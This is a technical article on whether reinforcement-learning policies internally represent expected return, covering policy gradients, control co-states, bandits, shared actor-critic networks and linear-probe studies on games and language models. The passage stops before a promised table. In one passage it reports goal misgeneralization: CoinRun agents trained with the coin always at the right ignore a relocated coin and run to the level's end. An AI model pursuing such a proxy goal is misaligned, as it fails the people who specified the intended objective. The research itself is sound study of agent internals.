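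Kakade's result also explains why log-probabilities measure advantage poorly without such a bonus. In his method, the natural policy gradient, each update adds a small multiple of the fitted advantage to the log-probability of each action. In the two-action state, with a step size of 0.1, the difference between the two log-probabilities grows by about 0.1 per update. It is about 1 after ten updates and about 10 after a hundred, while the gap in return stays at 1. To work out the gap in return from the finished policy, someone would have to know how long it had trained.

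### Continuous actions and the slope of value

A robot's action is often a continuous quantity, such as how hard to push, so the best push depends on how value changes near the current state. Control theorists usually minimise cost instead of maximising reward, so in this subsection V(x) is the lowest total cost from state x, which is the negative of the best possible return.

Take a one-dimensional system in which the agent controls the velocity directly, so that x′ = u, and pays a cost of ½(x² + u²) per unit of time. During a short time dt, it pays that cost and moves to x + u·dt, where the remaining cost is V(x + u·dt). The total is approximately

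V(x) + [½x² + ½u² + V′(x)·u] dt

Only ½u² + V′(x)·u depends on the action, and it is smallest at u = −V′(x). To choose the action, the agent needs the slope of V but not V(x). For the best action, the total must equal V(x), so the bracket must be zero, which gives V′(x)² = x². The solution in which cost rises with distance from zero is V(x) = ½x², so the best action is u = −x.

As in the linear quadratic regulator described earlier, x = 2 and x = −2 have the same value but opposite best actions. The slopes at these points, +2 and −2, distinguish them.

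The slope of V along the best path is called the co-state, a quantity from Pontryagin's minimum principle. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) apply it to recurrent policies, whose hidden state is a set of numbers carried from one step to the next as memory. The co-state follows an equation that is linear in the co-state, and several modern recurrent networks update their hidden states in the same form. Leeftink and colleagues prove that such a network can hold an exact linear copy of the co-state and produce the best actions. The proof assumes that the network observes the full state, effort has a quadratic cost, the network's weights match the dynamics of the problem, and its memory starts at the right value.

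This result concerns what a network can do, and training may not produce a network that does it. In the paper's experiments, most networks trained on reward alone held no more information about the co-state than a linear fit from the true state would supply.

The co-state determines more about return than a softmax policy's probabilities do. The probabilities leave a separate unknown constant in each state. Knowing the slope of the value function everywhere leaves only one for the whole task, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in value between its ends. In the example, adding up the slopes from 0 to 2 gives V(2) − V(0) = 2.

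However, the policy needs only the part of the value function's slope that its actions can affect. Suppose an agent controls a cart's velocity by pushing it, and cost accrues at a rate of half the sum of the squares of position, velocity and push. The best push is −(position + 1.73 × velocity). This equals −1 both for a cart at rest one unit from the target and for a cart at the target moving away at 0.58 units per second. The first cart's total future cost is 0.87 and the second's is 0.29, so an observer who saw only the push could not tell which cart it was or how much cost lay ahead.

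Leeftink and colleagues explain that the action can reveal even less under other costs. If effort is free but the motor has a maximum force, the best action is usually full force in one direction or the other, which reveals only the sign of the slope. If the cost is proportional to the size of the push, as with fuel, the best action is to coast until the slope passes a threshold.

A hidden state that matches the co-state doesn't prove that the network computed a value either. In the one-dimensional example, the co-state equals the position x, so a probe can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises in larger linear systems with quadratic costs and noisy sensors. Leeftink and colleagues show that the ideal hidden state there is a fixed matrix times the best estimate of the system's state, so a network that only estimated the system's state would pass the same linear probe.

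The argument also requires V to have a slope. In the maze, where the agent can quit for 0.5, the value falls smoothly with distance up to 68 steps and is flat at 0.5 beyond that. At 68 steps, where the slope changes abruptly, the agent has to compare the total return from continuing with the 0.5 from quitting, and the slopes on either side are not enough to make that comparison.

### Taking a sure payment or playing on

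A task can require that comparison everywhere. Suppose an agent is offered a sum of money and can either take it, which ends the game, or play on with a 0.6 chance of winning 10 and otherwise nothing. The expected return of playing on is 6, so an agent that maximises expected return takes every offer above 6 and refuses every offer below 6. An observer can therefore measure the expected return of playing on by varying the offer and noting where the agent's choice changes.

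This doesn't contradict the proofs that only gaps between actions matter. The agent still acts on a gap, x − 6, and would act the same way if both options paid 100 more. We can recover the level because we know the return from taking the offer. The same method works on a partly random policy. With τ = 1 and an offer of 5, the best policy plays on with probability 0.73. Its two log-probabilities differ by 1, and adding this to the offer of 5 gives 6, the value of playing on.

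With only one gamble, a network could pass this test without estimating the gamble's value. It needs only a single unit that switches on when the offer exceeds 6, and training can find that threshold by trial and error and store it as a fixed weight. A harder version changes the gamble each time, for example by showing a chance p of winning a prize z. The switching point is then p × z, so the agent should take an offer of 6.5 when the gamble is worth 6 and refuse it when the gamble is worth 7.

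Suppose the network sees the gamble before the offer. Its activations just before the offer arrives must differ between any two gambles with different expected returns, or it would answer some offer wrongly. So a policy that always chooses correctly must hold enough information at that moment to determine the expected return of playing on. This argument depends only on the policy's behaviour and doesn't involve a critic.

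This leaves open how the network represents the information, though. It could hold p and z in separate units and multiply them only when the offer arrives. If p and z are independent and uniformly distributed, p from 0 to 1 and z from 0 to 10, the best linear fit to p × z from these two units has an R² of 0.86. A linear probe would therefore appear to find expected return in a layer that had only copied two numbers from the screen. If the offer and the gamble arrive together, the later layers need to hold only "take" or "refuse".

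The argument also weakens for agents that are good but not perfect. If offers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the perfect agent for the original gamble earns 6.8 on average. An agent that switches at 6.5 earns 0.0125 less, and one that switches at 8 earns 0.2 less, or about 3%. The loss grows with the square of the error, so training corrects small mistakes only weakly, and an agent can earn 97% of the maximum with an estimate that is a third too high. An agent trained only on offers of 2 and 9 could switch anywhere between them and still earn the maximum in training.

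The switching point equals expected return only if the agent maximises expected return. An agent that valued money by its square root would value playing on at 0.6 × √10 ≈ 1.9 and switch at 1.9² = 3.6. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to risk in roughly this sense, so a trained agent's switching point may reflect its attitude to risk as well as its estimate of return.

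### Remembering what each option has paid

In a bandit task, named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown payoffs. Unlike in the gambles above, it can't see everything it needs, because its surroundings look the same at every step. It can work out which arm is better only from its memory of past choices and rewards.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) notes that if each arm pays either 1 or 0 with a fixed, unknown probability, the best policy needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each arm. When all probabilities are equally likely at the start, an arm with s successes and f failures has an estimated payoff of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). An arm with three successes and one failure and an arm with one success and no failures both have an estimated payoff of 0.67.

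With two pulls left and no discounting, the best policy starts with the less familiar of those two arms. Doing so is worth 1.39 in total, compared with 1.37 for starting with the other, because the agent learns more from the less familiar arm and can use what it learns on the second pull. An agent that remembered only the estimated payoffs would miss this difference.

In bandit theory, the Gittins index of an arm is the sure payment per step at which an agent would be indifferent between taking the payment and trying the arm, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. Suppose two steps remain and the agent can try an untried arm or take a sure payment x at each step. Trying the arm gives 0.5 on average. After a success, which happens half the time, the agent stays with the arm for an expected 0.67, and after a failure it takes x. The expected total is 0.83 + 0.5x, compared with 2x for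 taking the payment twice, and the two are equal at x = 0.56. This index is higher than the arm's average payoff of 0.5 because the first try also gives the agent information that improves its second choice.

With two unknown arms and a long future, the best policy chooses the arm with the higher index, so the second arm takes the place of the offer. If two histories of the first arm give it different indices, some history of the second arm may give it an index between them. The agent should then choose a different arm after each of the first arm's two histories, so its memory has to distinguish them. Memory therefore has to carry information about each arm's worth on an absolute scale, and the expected return of the whole situation is a function of the counts for all arms.

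Mikulik and colleagues tested whether trained networks work this way. They trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks, four of them two-armed bandits, with new payoffs in every 20-step episode. The bandit agents earned almost exactly as much as the best possible policy. Networks that had no memory and saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse, so the tasks required the agent to track its past.

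They then compared the hidden states with the numbers that an ideal agent would store. For each task, they reduced the hidden states to a few main dimensions and trained small neural networks to convert between these and the ideal agent's numbers. Converting the trained networks' states into the ideal ones was accurate, but the reverse was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks kept more information than they needed. For an ideal agent, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same two-to-one count, but a trained network may store them as different states, because nothing in training rewards the most compact memory.

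The bandit result is weak evidence that training created a record of payoffs, because in these tasks the conversion often worked just as well on untrained networks. Mikulik and colleagues call this a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history of inputs to a different state, so a second network can use that state to count the successes in the history. The agents were also trained with a value loss, so even a clear result would not have shown that a policy develops such a record without a critic.

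Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied a broader set of tasks in which the agent can't see the full state. The best action in such tasks depends on the past only through the belief, the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed. During training, the networks' hidden states came to carry more information about relevant parts of the belief and less about irrelevant parts. This is better evidence of learning than the bandit result, since a random reservoir would not become more selective. However, these networks were learning to output Q, so return was their training target. Also, a belief contains what an agent needs to work out its expected return, but the agent may use the belief to choose well without working out that return.

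### Which tasks require the level of return

A policy doesn't need to encode the level of return when every available action leads to the same future, as when an agent chooses between two buttons in a game of fixed length and the choice affects nothing later. The future return then adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The level matters when actions differ in how much future return they preserve.

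The assembly line of Garcin and colleagues can be on either side of this line. They chose it to show that an actor needs only "accept" and "reject", and that is true if the agent can always tell whether a part is sound. Suppose instead that it is unsure and gives the current part a probability p of being sound. Accepting earns 1 and continues if the part is sound, and earns nothing and ends the episode if it isn't. If the remaining parts are worth V in total, accepting is worth p(1 + V) and rejecting is worth (1 − p) + V. The agent should accept only if

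p > (1 + V) / (2 + V)

On the last part V is 0, and the inspector should accept if p is above 0.5. If the remaining parts are worth 3, it should accept only if p is above 0.8. An uncertain inspector therefore has to know roughly how much return lies ahead, which a certain one can ignore. It could do this by tracking the number of parts left, and the policy might hold only that number and a learned rule for how cautious to be.

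| Task | What the best action depends on | What the policy can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, same future after either | Which return is higher | The level, and the size of the gap |
| The same, with an entropy bonus | The size of the gap | The level |
| Robot control with a quadratic cost of effort | The slope of value in the directions the action affects | The level, and the rest of the slope |
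| Assembly line, defects obvious | Whether the part is sound | The return from later parts |
| Assembly line, defects uncertain | The probability that the part is sound, and the return from later parts | Any amount it will receive regardless |
| Sure payment or play on | The return of playing on, against a known amount | Any amount it will receive regardless |
| Two bandit arms, unknown payoffs | The record of each arm | The order in which an arm's rewards came |

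The same distinction applies to language models. A model that gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has to find the answer most likely to be right, but it doesn't need to estimate whether that likelihood is 20% or 90%. If it can also get 0.3 by declining to answer, it should decline whenever its chance of success is below 0.3, and that chance is its expected return from answering. A model that can abandon a half-finished solution and start again must similarly compare the current attempt's chance of success with that of a new one.

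## Whether layers shared with the critic leave return information in the policy

Training can cause a policy to encode an estimate of return even when its task gives it no reason to. This happens most directly when the policy shares layers with a critic, because the critic's errors then change weights that the policy also uses.

### How the critic's error reaches the policy's layers

A PPO agent with a shared trunk maximises a single objective, which *Beyond Softmax* (2025) writes as

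J(θ) = E[ L_CLIP − c₁ · ½(V(s_t) − V̂_t)² + c₂ · H ]

L_CLIP is the clipped policy objective, V̂_t is the batch's estimate of the return, and H is the policy's entropy. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the value error and the entropy bonus. Garcin and colleagues, for example, used 0.5 and 0.01.

Suppose a trunk's last layer has only two units, z1 and z2. The policy chooses between left, with a score of 2·z1, and right, with a score of 0. The critic estimates V = 3·z2. When z1 is 0.5 and z2 is 0.4, the policy goes left with probability 0.73 and the critic predicts 1.2.

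Suppose the return in the batch is 2. The gradient of the value term with respect to the last shared layer is c₁(V̂ − V)w, where w holds the value head's weights, here 0 for z1 and 3 for z2. With c₁ = 0.5, the value term pushes z2 up with strength 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 and doesn't push z1. The policy term affects only z1. If the agent went left and the estimated advantage was 0.5, the policy term pushes z1 up with strength 0.5 × 0.27 × 2 = 0.27.

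Backpropagation sends the gradients from the policy and the critic through the shared layers, and each weight there changes according to their sum. Training therefore shapes these layers to produce both a good z1 for the policy and a good z2 for the critic.

### Features that the actor ignores

Deleting the value head from this network removes the multiplication by 3, but the trunk still computes z2 in every state, so a linear probe can recover the critic's estimate exactly. However, z2 has no effect on the policy's actions. Setting it to 0 or to 100 leaves the probability of going left at 0.73.

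The actor will keep ignoring z2 only if z2 doesn't help it choose an action. Whether it helps depends on the task. Training adjusts the actor's weight on z2 whenever the gap in return between left and right tends to rise or fall with z2. In the maze where the agent can quit for 0.5, continuing is better when its expected return is above 0.5, so an actor there could benefit from a value feature that critic training had produced in the shared trunk.

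The two-unit example extends to networks of realistic size. A softmax converts scores to probabilities using only the differences between the scores. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* also has to allow for this when it splits a model's scores for forward, left and right into contributions from each component. With k actions there are k − 1 independent differences, and each is a weighted sum of the last shared layer's activations, so at most k − 1 directions in that layer can change the action probabilities.

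*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) studies a network whose last shared layer has 512 units, in a game with 9 actions. At most 8 directions in that layer affect the policy, and at least 504 don't. The value head reads one direction, which can overlap with the 8. A random direction would have on average 8/512, or 1.6%, of its squared length in the space those 8 span. Training doesn't choose directions at random, so the real overlap could be much larger, but the layer has many other directions that could hold return information the policy ignores.

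This separation holds only for the last shared layer. A unit in an earlier layer can feed both z1 and z2. Suppose a unit u switches on when a buzzsaw is ahead, raising the score for jumping and lowering the critic's estimate. A researcher who probed that layer would find that u predicts lower return and that switching u off stops the agent from jumping. The policy jumps because there is a buzzsaw, but the researcher could easily conclude that it jumps because its expected return is low.

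### Editing a network that plays CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a real network. They trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The policy and critic shared every layer except the last, which had one unit for value and nine for the actions. The coin is the only reward, so the value output estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step.

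They traced the value output back to the third of the network's five convolutional layers using integrated gradients. This method scales the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the value output responds to each activation along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if the layer's activations were all zero. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features, which detected coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Coins mostly raised the value estimate and hazards mostly lowered it.

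To test whether these features mattered, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights that read from this layer so that they ignored one feature's direction. They ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
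| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent about 34 times as likely to fail because of a buzzsaw and barely changed its other failures. The edited agent still did much better than the original network with invisible buzzsaws, so the network had other ways to detect them. Removing the left-moving enemy feature also raised failures from right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

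The researchers found these features by looking for what drives the value estimate, and the policy turned out to depend on them too, so the critic and the actor share object detectors in the middle of the trunk. This doesn't show that the actor responds to expected return, because each edit removed the network's information about an object. The damage was also specific to that object, as one would expect if the policy responds directly to buzzsaws and enemies.

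Two errors by the critic hint that the actor may not follow the value estimate from moment to moment. In one, the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and its value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error changed the agent's behaviour. Hilton and colleagues attribute this to how brief the errors were, and two single-step cases are weak evidence. A policy could also use expected return in general but have no reason to act differently at those moments.

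### What happens when the networks are separate

If the return information in the policy came mainly from the critic's gradient, giving the actor its own network should reduce that information. Garcin and colleagues tested this on Procgen's 16 games with PPO, PPG, and DCPG, a close relative of PPG that trains its critic on delayed value targets. They trained each algorithm with a shared trunk and with separate networks, for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game.

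At the end of training they collected a batch of play and sampled 4,096 moments from finished episodes. They then estimated the mutual information between the features and the returns that followed, using a nearest-neighbour method that, roughly, checks whether moments with similar features also had similar returns.

In PPO, separating the actor and critic networks raised information about return by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic, while the actor's information about which level it was playing fell by 20%. If the actor had held return information only because it shared layers with the critic, one would expect separation to reduce that information.

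Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The separate critic can affect the actor only through the advantage estimates, and these might train the actor's network to extract whatever the critic extracts. Alternatively, the critic might change how the agent plays, and so change the data. If the agent visits situations in which the screen contains more information about future reward, more of that information will pass through the actor's layers, even if those layers are no better at extracting it.

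To tell these apart, they measured how much information the observations themselves carried about return and calculated what share of it the actor's features kept. They did the same for information about the level:

| Algorithm | Networks | Share of return information kept | Share of level information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| PPO | Separate | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| PPG | Shared | 85.9% | 70.0% |
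| PPG | Separate | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| DCPG | Shared | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| DCPG | Separate | 92.3% | 76.4% |

In PPO, the actor retained nearly the same share of the observations' return information with and without the critic's gradient, and none of the three differences in that column is statistically significant. If the actor's total return information rose by 37% while its share stayed at about 90%, the observations must have carried roughly a third more. For PPO, this supports the data explanation and counts against the teaching one. The comparison can't distinguish the two explanations for PPG and DCPG, because both deliberately train the actor to predict return.

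The critic can affect what data the policy collects because PPO also uses its value estimates for later states. Errors in those estimates bias the average update, unlike errors in the baseline. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, overestimating a state's value by 0.5 adds about 0.025 to the estimated advantage of an action that leads there. Over many updates, small errors like this can lead the policy to visit some parts of the game more and others less.

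The 37% figure needs some caution, because the two arrangements differed in more than their architecture. The shared network made three training passes over each batch, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine. The separate agents also scored higher, and a more reliable player's return depends less on luck, which could make it easier to predict from the screen even without any special influence from the critic.

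In another experiment, which avoids the first of these problems, Garcin and colleagues kept the networks separate and the number of passes fixed, and added an extra training objective to the critic alone. One such objective, MICo, arranges features so that distances between them reflect differences in value. Applying MICo to the critic usually increased the information about return in the observations. This is more direct evidence that the critic influences what data the agent collects, though the influence generally made performance worse.

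Mutual information counts return information in any format, so the 90% figures also don't show whether a linear probe could read return as easily from the separate actor as from the shared trunk. The trunk's value head needs return in linear form.

If a shared layer groups moments with similar rewards, that does not prove the critic's gradient created the grouping. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects, using a network with a shared 64-unit layer below its actor and critic heads. After training, moments with similar rewards lay close together in that layer. An untrained network showed a similar pattern when its input came from a separate model that had already learned to compress the camera images, but not when its input was the raw images. The plots cover only three episodes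 and show immediate reward, which rises as the gripper nears the object, rather than return. Even so, they show that such a pattern can come from the input.

### Training the actor to predict return

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPG to keep the benefits of sharing layers between the actor and critic while avoiding the drawbacks. Sharing lets the two use each other's features, but it requires choosing a weight for each loss, and improving one objective can interfere with the other. It also pushes both to train on the same data for the same number of passes, although the critic can tolerate many more.

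PPG alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains separate policy and value networks. After 32 rounds of this, in the setting that Cobbe and colleagues used, the auxiliary phase trains the policy network on

L = ½(V_π(s_t) − V̂_t)² + β · KL[π_old, π]

V_π is the extra value head, which shares every layer with the policy except the last, and the KL term penalizes changes to the action probabilities. The extra head serves only to shape the policy's features, and the algorithm never uses it to compute advantages.

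The penalty lets the auxiliary phase write return information freely into the spare directions of the last shared layer, because the action scores ignore changes along them. In the two-unit network, this phase could make z2 arbitrarily accurate while the policy still went left with probability 0.73. The next policy phase can then use the new feature if it helps. PPG's design should therefore leave readable return information in the policy, and Garcin and colleagues found that the separate PPG actor kept 94.1% of what was available.

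However, the head's targets come from all 32 preceding rounds, so it learns roughly the average value across recent versions of the policy rather than the current policy's value, as *DNA* (2022) points out. If a state's value rose steadily from 1 to 2 over those rounds, the target would average about 1.5. *DNA* instead trains the policy network to match the current value network's output, also with a penalty on changing the policy.

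Cobbe and colleagues also tried PPG with a single network. In the policy phase, they blocked the value gradient at the last shared layer, so the value head learned from the trunk's features without changing them. In the auxiliary phase, they let the gradient through. This version performed almost as well as the one with two networks. An engineer can therefore share a trunk between policy and critic and still choose when the critic's gradient changes it.

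Researchers disagree about whether the actor needs to share features with the critic. Cobbe and colleagues report that sharing is critical on Procgen and that PPO with fully separate networks does worse there. Garcin and colleagues found the opposite, with separate networks beating even a shared one that had four times as many parameters. They cite PPG as earlier evidence for separation, but PPG also transfers features between its separate networks.

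The number of training passes may explain part of the conflict. Garcin and colleagues trained their separate critic for nine passes and the actor for one, and Cobbe and colleagues had found that a single pass is close to optimal for the policy when the critic trains enough. A PPO agent with separate networks but the usual three passes for each would overtrain the actor and undertrain the critic. Training length also differed, with one group training for 100 million steps and the other for 25 million.

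Researchers also disagree about why PPG works. Cobbe and colleagues credited both the features that the actor gains from predicting return and the extra training for the critic, and they found that very frequent auxiliary phases hurt performance. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) reports that agents performed just as well with less reuse of data for the value function and more frequent distillation, provided the penalty on changing the policy stayed strong and the data stayed diverse.

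Larger batches make the training data more diverse. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the auxiliary phase trains on N times as much data as a single policy round, where N is the number of policy rounds before it. In the setup of Garcin and colleagues, this is about 524,000 steps of play instead of 16,000. The actor's score and its information about return rose only with such large, varied batches. Its information about which level it was playing rose mainly because of the additional gradient updates, regardless of how varied the data were.

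Return may not be the important thing to predict. Garcin and colleagues also trained actors to predict the game's dynamics, or how its state changes from one step to the next. This improved performance in PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not in PPO. MICo, which builds value differences into the actor's features, generally made performance worse. Garcin and colleagues suggest that what the actor learns to predict matters less than whether it holds across levels. If so, distillation reliably leaves return information in the policy, but the improvement in play is poor evidence that the policy relies on it.

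### From a shared trunk to a deployed policy

If the policy and critic shared a trunk, a linear probe on that trunk could predict return at the end of training at least as accurately as the deleted value head did, because the value head was itself a linear probe. This holds only for the policy as it acted during training. In the state where left is worth 2 and right is worth 1, an agent that goes left with probability 0.73 has an expected return of 1.73. If the deployed version always takes the more probable action, its expected return is 2, but the features the critic trained will still tend to encode 1.73. The guarantee may also no longer hold after further training with a critic-free method such as GRPO, because the new objective does not directly train the trunk to preserve the information the value head used.

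The return information may also fail to carry over to new situations, which is a more serious problem. When Hilton and colleagues trained their CoinRun network on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. These agents finished over 99.9% of the training levels but only about 63% of unseen ones. The shared layers held return information, but much of it was specific to levels that a deployed agent might never see again.

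A return estimate can also stop matching what the agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, then placed the coin at random. The agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The researchers also found that the actor had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. Reading a critic's estimate from a policy's activations in an unfamiliar level may therefore reveal which states the critic favoured without correctly predicting where the agent will go.

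## What probes find in policies that no critic's gradient has reached

When the actor has its own network, no value head has been trained on its layers, so return is not guaranteed to be linearly decodable from them. Garcin and colleagues found that separate PPO actors kept about 90% of the information about return that their observations contained. Their measure counts that information in any form, while a linear probe can detect only what is linearly decodable. Researchers have applied linear probes to actors trained beside a separate critic and to language models, which often train without a critic.

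### Pong

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues probed agents that play Pong, in work they posted on LessWrong as a status update and describe as an initial exploration. The agents trained with PPO, first against themselves and then against a mixture of their current and earlier versions. The researchers mostly studied the most capable agent that had separate policy and value networks. They thought its policy network would probably need some internal representation of value to choose moves.

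Dumas and colleagues fitted two kinds of probe to the activations of each network. The supervised probe learned to reproduce the critic's output for the same observation. The unsupervised probe used no labels. It relied on the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss, so a moment worth +0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. They recorded each moment from both players' sides and trained the probe to give opposite values for the two views. A probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy this rule, so they added a second loss term to discourage that solution. The technique adapts Contrast-Consistent Search, which researchers first used to look for truth-like directions in language models.

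Both kinds of probe found value in the critic's late layers. In the actor's last layer, the supervised probe recovered value, but the unsupervised one instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was moving towards. Changing the weight of the second term didn't help much. The researchers report that the same ball features dominated the middle layers.

The unsupervised probe failed because the side the ball is on also reverses when the players swap places, so it satisfies the rule about opposite answers as well as value does. The second term, which penalises answers near 0, can then favour the ball's side. Suppose value is close to 0 for 90% of a rally and close to +1 or −1 for the rest, while the ball-side feature is always +1 or −1. The ball-side feature would score better on that term. The result shows that the ball's position stands out more in the actor's activations than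 value does, but value may still be encoded there.

The supervised probe's success is also weak evidence, because the critic that supplied its labels rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could match such labels with a single feature that detects when the ball is behind the paddle, and a policy has to track the ball whether or not it estimates return. A good estimate of expected return would fall earlier, when the paddle could no longer reach the ball in time. Dumas and colleagues also computed no score for their probes and never compared the probes' outputs with the rewards that followed. Their evidence is recordings of games shown beside those outputs.

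A commenter on the post suggested editing the game so that the paddle misses by a larger and larger margin, then checking whether the probe's output falls as expected return should. One of the researchers proposed avoiding the critic's labels by fitting the probe to the rewards themselves, for example by training its value at one step to equal the next reward plus its discounted value at the next step. He also suggested requiring the probe to rate the policy above noisy copies of that policy, which needs no reward labels. The post reports no results from these proposals.

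### A control problem with a known answer

Leeftink and colleagues avoided unreliable labels by choosing a task small enough to solve numerically. They argue that the memory of a recurrent policy can hold the co-state, the slope of the lowest remaining cost with respect to the state. Their experiment tests whether training on reward produces such a memory.

The task uses the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of electrical activity in a nerve cell. It has a voltage v and a slower variable w, and the agent applies a push u between −1 and 1:

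v′ = v − v³/3 − w + u

w′ = v

The system cycles indefinitely if left alone. The agent has 500 steps to bring both variables to zero and hold them there, and it incurs a running penalty of 0.1(v² + w²) + 0.05u². It observes only v/2, so it needs memory to infer w from changes in the voltage.

Leeftink and colleagues gave the actor and the critic separate recurrent networks and trained them with PPO for about 154 million steps. They computed the best trajectories from 500 starting points, which gave them the true co-state at every moment. They then ran each trained policy from the same starting points and fitted a linear probe from its 64 memory units to the true co-state, using 80% of the trajectories for fitting and the remaining 20% for testing.

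Because the co-state is a function of the state, a probe could predict it well from a memory that held only the state. A linear fit from the true state to the true co-state has an R² of 0.870. This is the most a policy could score if its memory held a perfect copy of the state and nothing else, so only a higher score is evidence that the memory holds the co-state. Leeftink and colleagues recomputed this reference score for the states each policy visited and reported how far the probe's score was above or below it. The table gives averages over 10 training runs.

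| Type of recurrent network | Probe's R², reward training only | Difference from reference | Probe's R², with an extra loss | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

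The LSTM and GRU update their memory nonlinearly, while the other four networks use updates that are linear in the memory. In theory, networks with linear updates can hold the co-state exactly. With reward training alone, only S6, one of the linear designs, beat the reference by more than two standard deviations. A linear fit from the state leaves about 14% of the variance in the co-state unexplained, and S6's memory accounted for about a third of that. The other three linear designs did no better than the GRU.

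The LSTM's low score has at least two possible explanations. Its memory tracked the state itself less well than the others' did, with an R² of 0.81 compared with 0.93 or more. The probe may also have missed anything held in the LSTM's cell state, a second set of memory values, because the formula in the paper suggests it read only the hidden state.

The cost function is one possible reason reward training might not produce a precise co-state here. Let λ be the slope of the remaining cost in the direction of v. The best push minimises 0.05u² + λu, which gives u = −10λ, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Any slope above 0.1 gives the same full push in the negative direction, whether it is 0.2 or 2. The policy therefore needs an accurate slope only when it is close to zero, and otherwise needs just the sign.

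The table's last two columns come from a second set of runs, in which the actor's memory was also trained to match the slope of the critic's estimate through a linear map. This loss changes the actor's weights, so the actors are no longer free of the critic's influence, and the method resembles value distillation. It raised every type of network except the LRU clearly above the reference. The LSTM improved the most, while the GRU scored highest and explained nearly two thirds of the variance that the state does not. Most of these networks could therefore hold the co-state, but training on reward alone had not led them to do so.

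The extra loss also improved performance on harder tasks, in which simulated robots had to run or walk with incomplete information. S6 had the highest return of the three memory types on two humanoid robots before the loss was added, and gained only slightly from it. The GRU and LSTM gained more. These gains fit the idea that information about value is useful and that ordinary training had left some of it out. But the loss also made the memories better at tracking the state, which might explain some or all of the gains in return. On the FitzHugh–Nagumo task, for example, the GRU's R² for the state rose from 0.93 to 0.99.

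Leeftink and colleagues probed for the slope of value, not value itself. Close to the target, the remaining cost is approximately quadratic in the state, so a linear probe for it could fail even on a memory that held the slope perfectly. Their results count against the idea that reward training reliably produces return information beyond what follows from the state, at least on this task. The results don't show whether the policies held the level of return in some other form.

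### A language model's chance of success

The most extensive evidence comes from Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. They train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected return of a question is the model's probability of answering it correctly. Their method, POISE, estimates this probability with a linear probe on activations the policy already produces. The probe serves as the critic, but its gradient never reaches the policy.

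Before using the probe in training, Choi and colleagues tested it on four released models: Qwen3-4B, two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. For each question, they sampled several responses. The probe's input for each response had three parts:

- the activations of one middle or later layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the question
- the activations of the same layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning
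- the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain it was as it wrote

The probe's target was the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If the model wrote eight responses and six were correct, the target for a correct response would be 5/7, or 0.71, and the target for a wrong one would be 6/7, or 0.86. Because the target leaves out the response's own reward, the probe has to estimate how likely this model is to answer the question correctly on another attempt, and can't succeed by judging whether the current response is right.

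Choi and colleagues then compared the probe's predictions on new questions with the model's average reward over eight responses. As a baseline, they used a critic that started as a copy of the policy and trained on the same 4,096 examples. For GPT-OSS-120B, they trained only a small set of weights added to the critic, because the full model did not fit in memory. The table shows the Pearson correlation r between prediction and average reward, with the critic's score before the probe's. The square of r is the R² that the predictions would have after the best linear rescaling.

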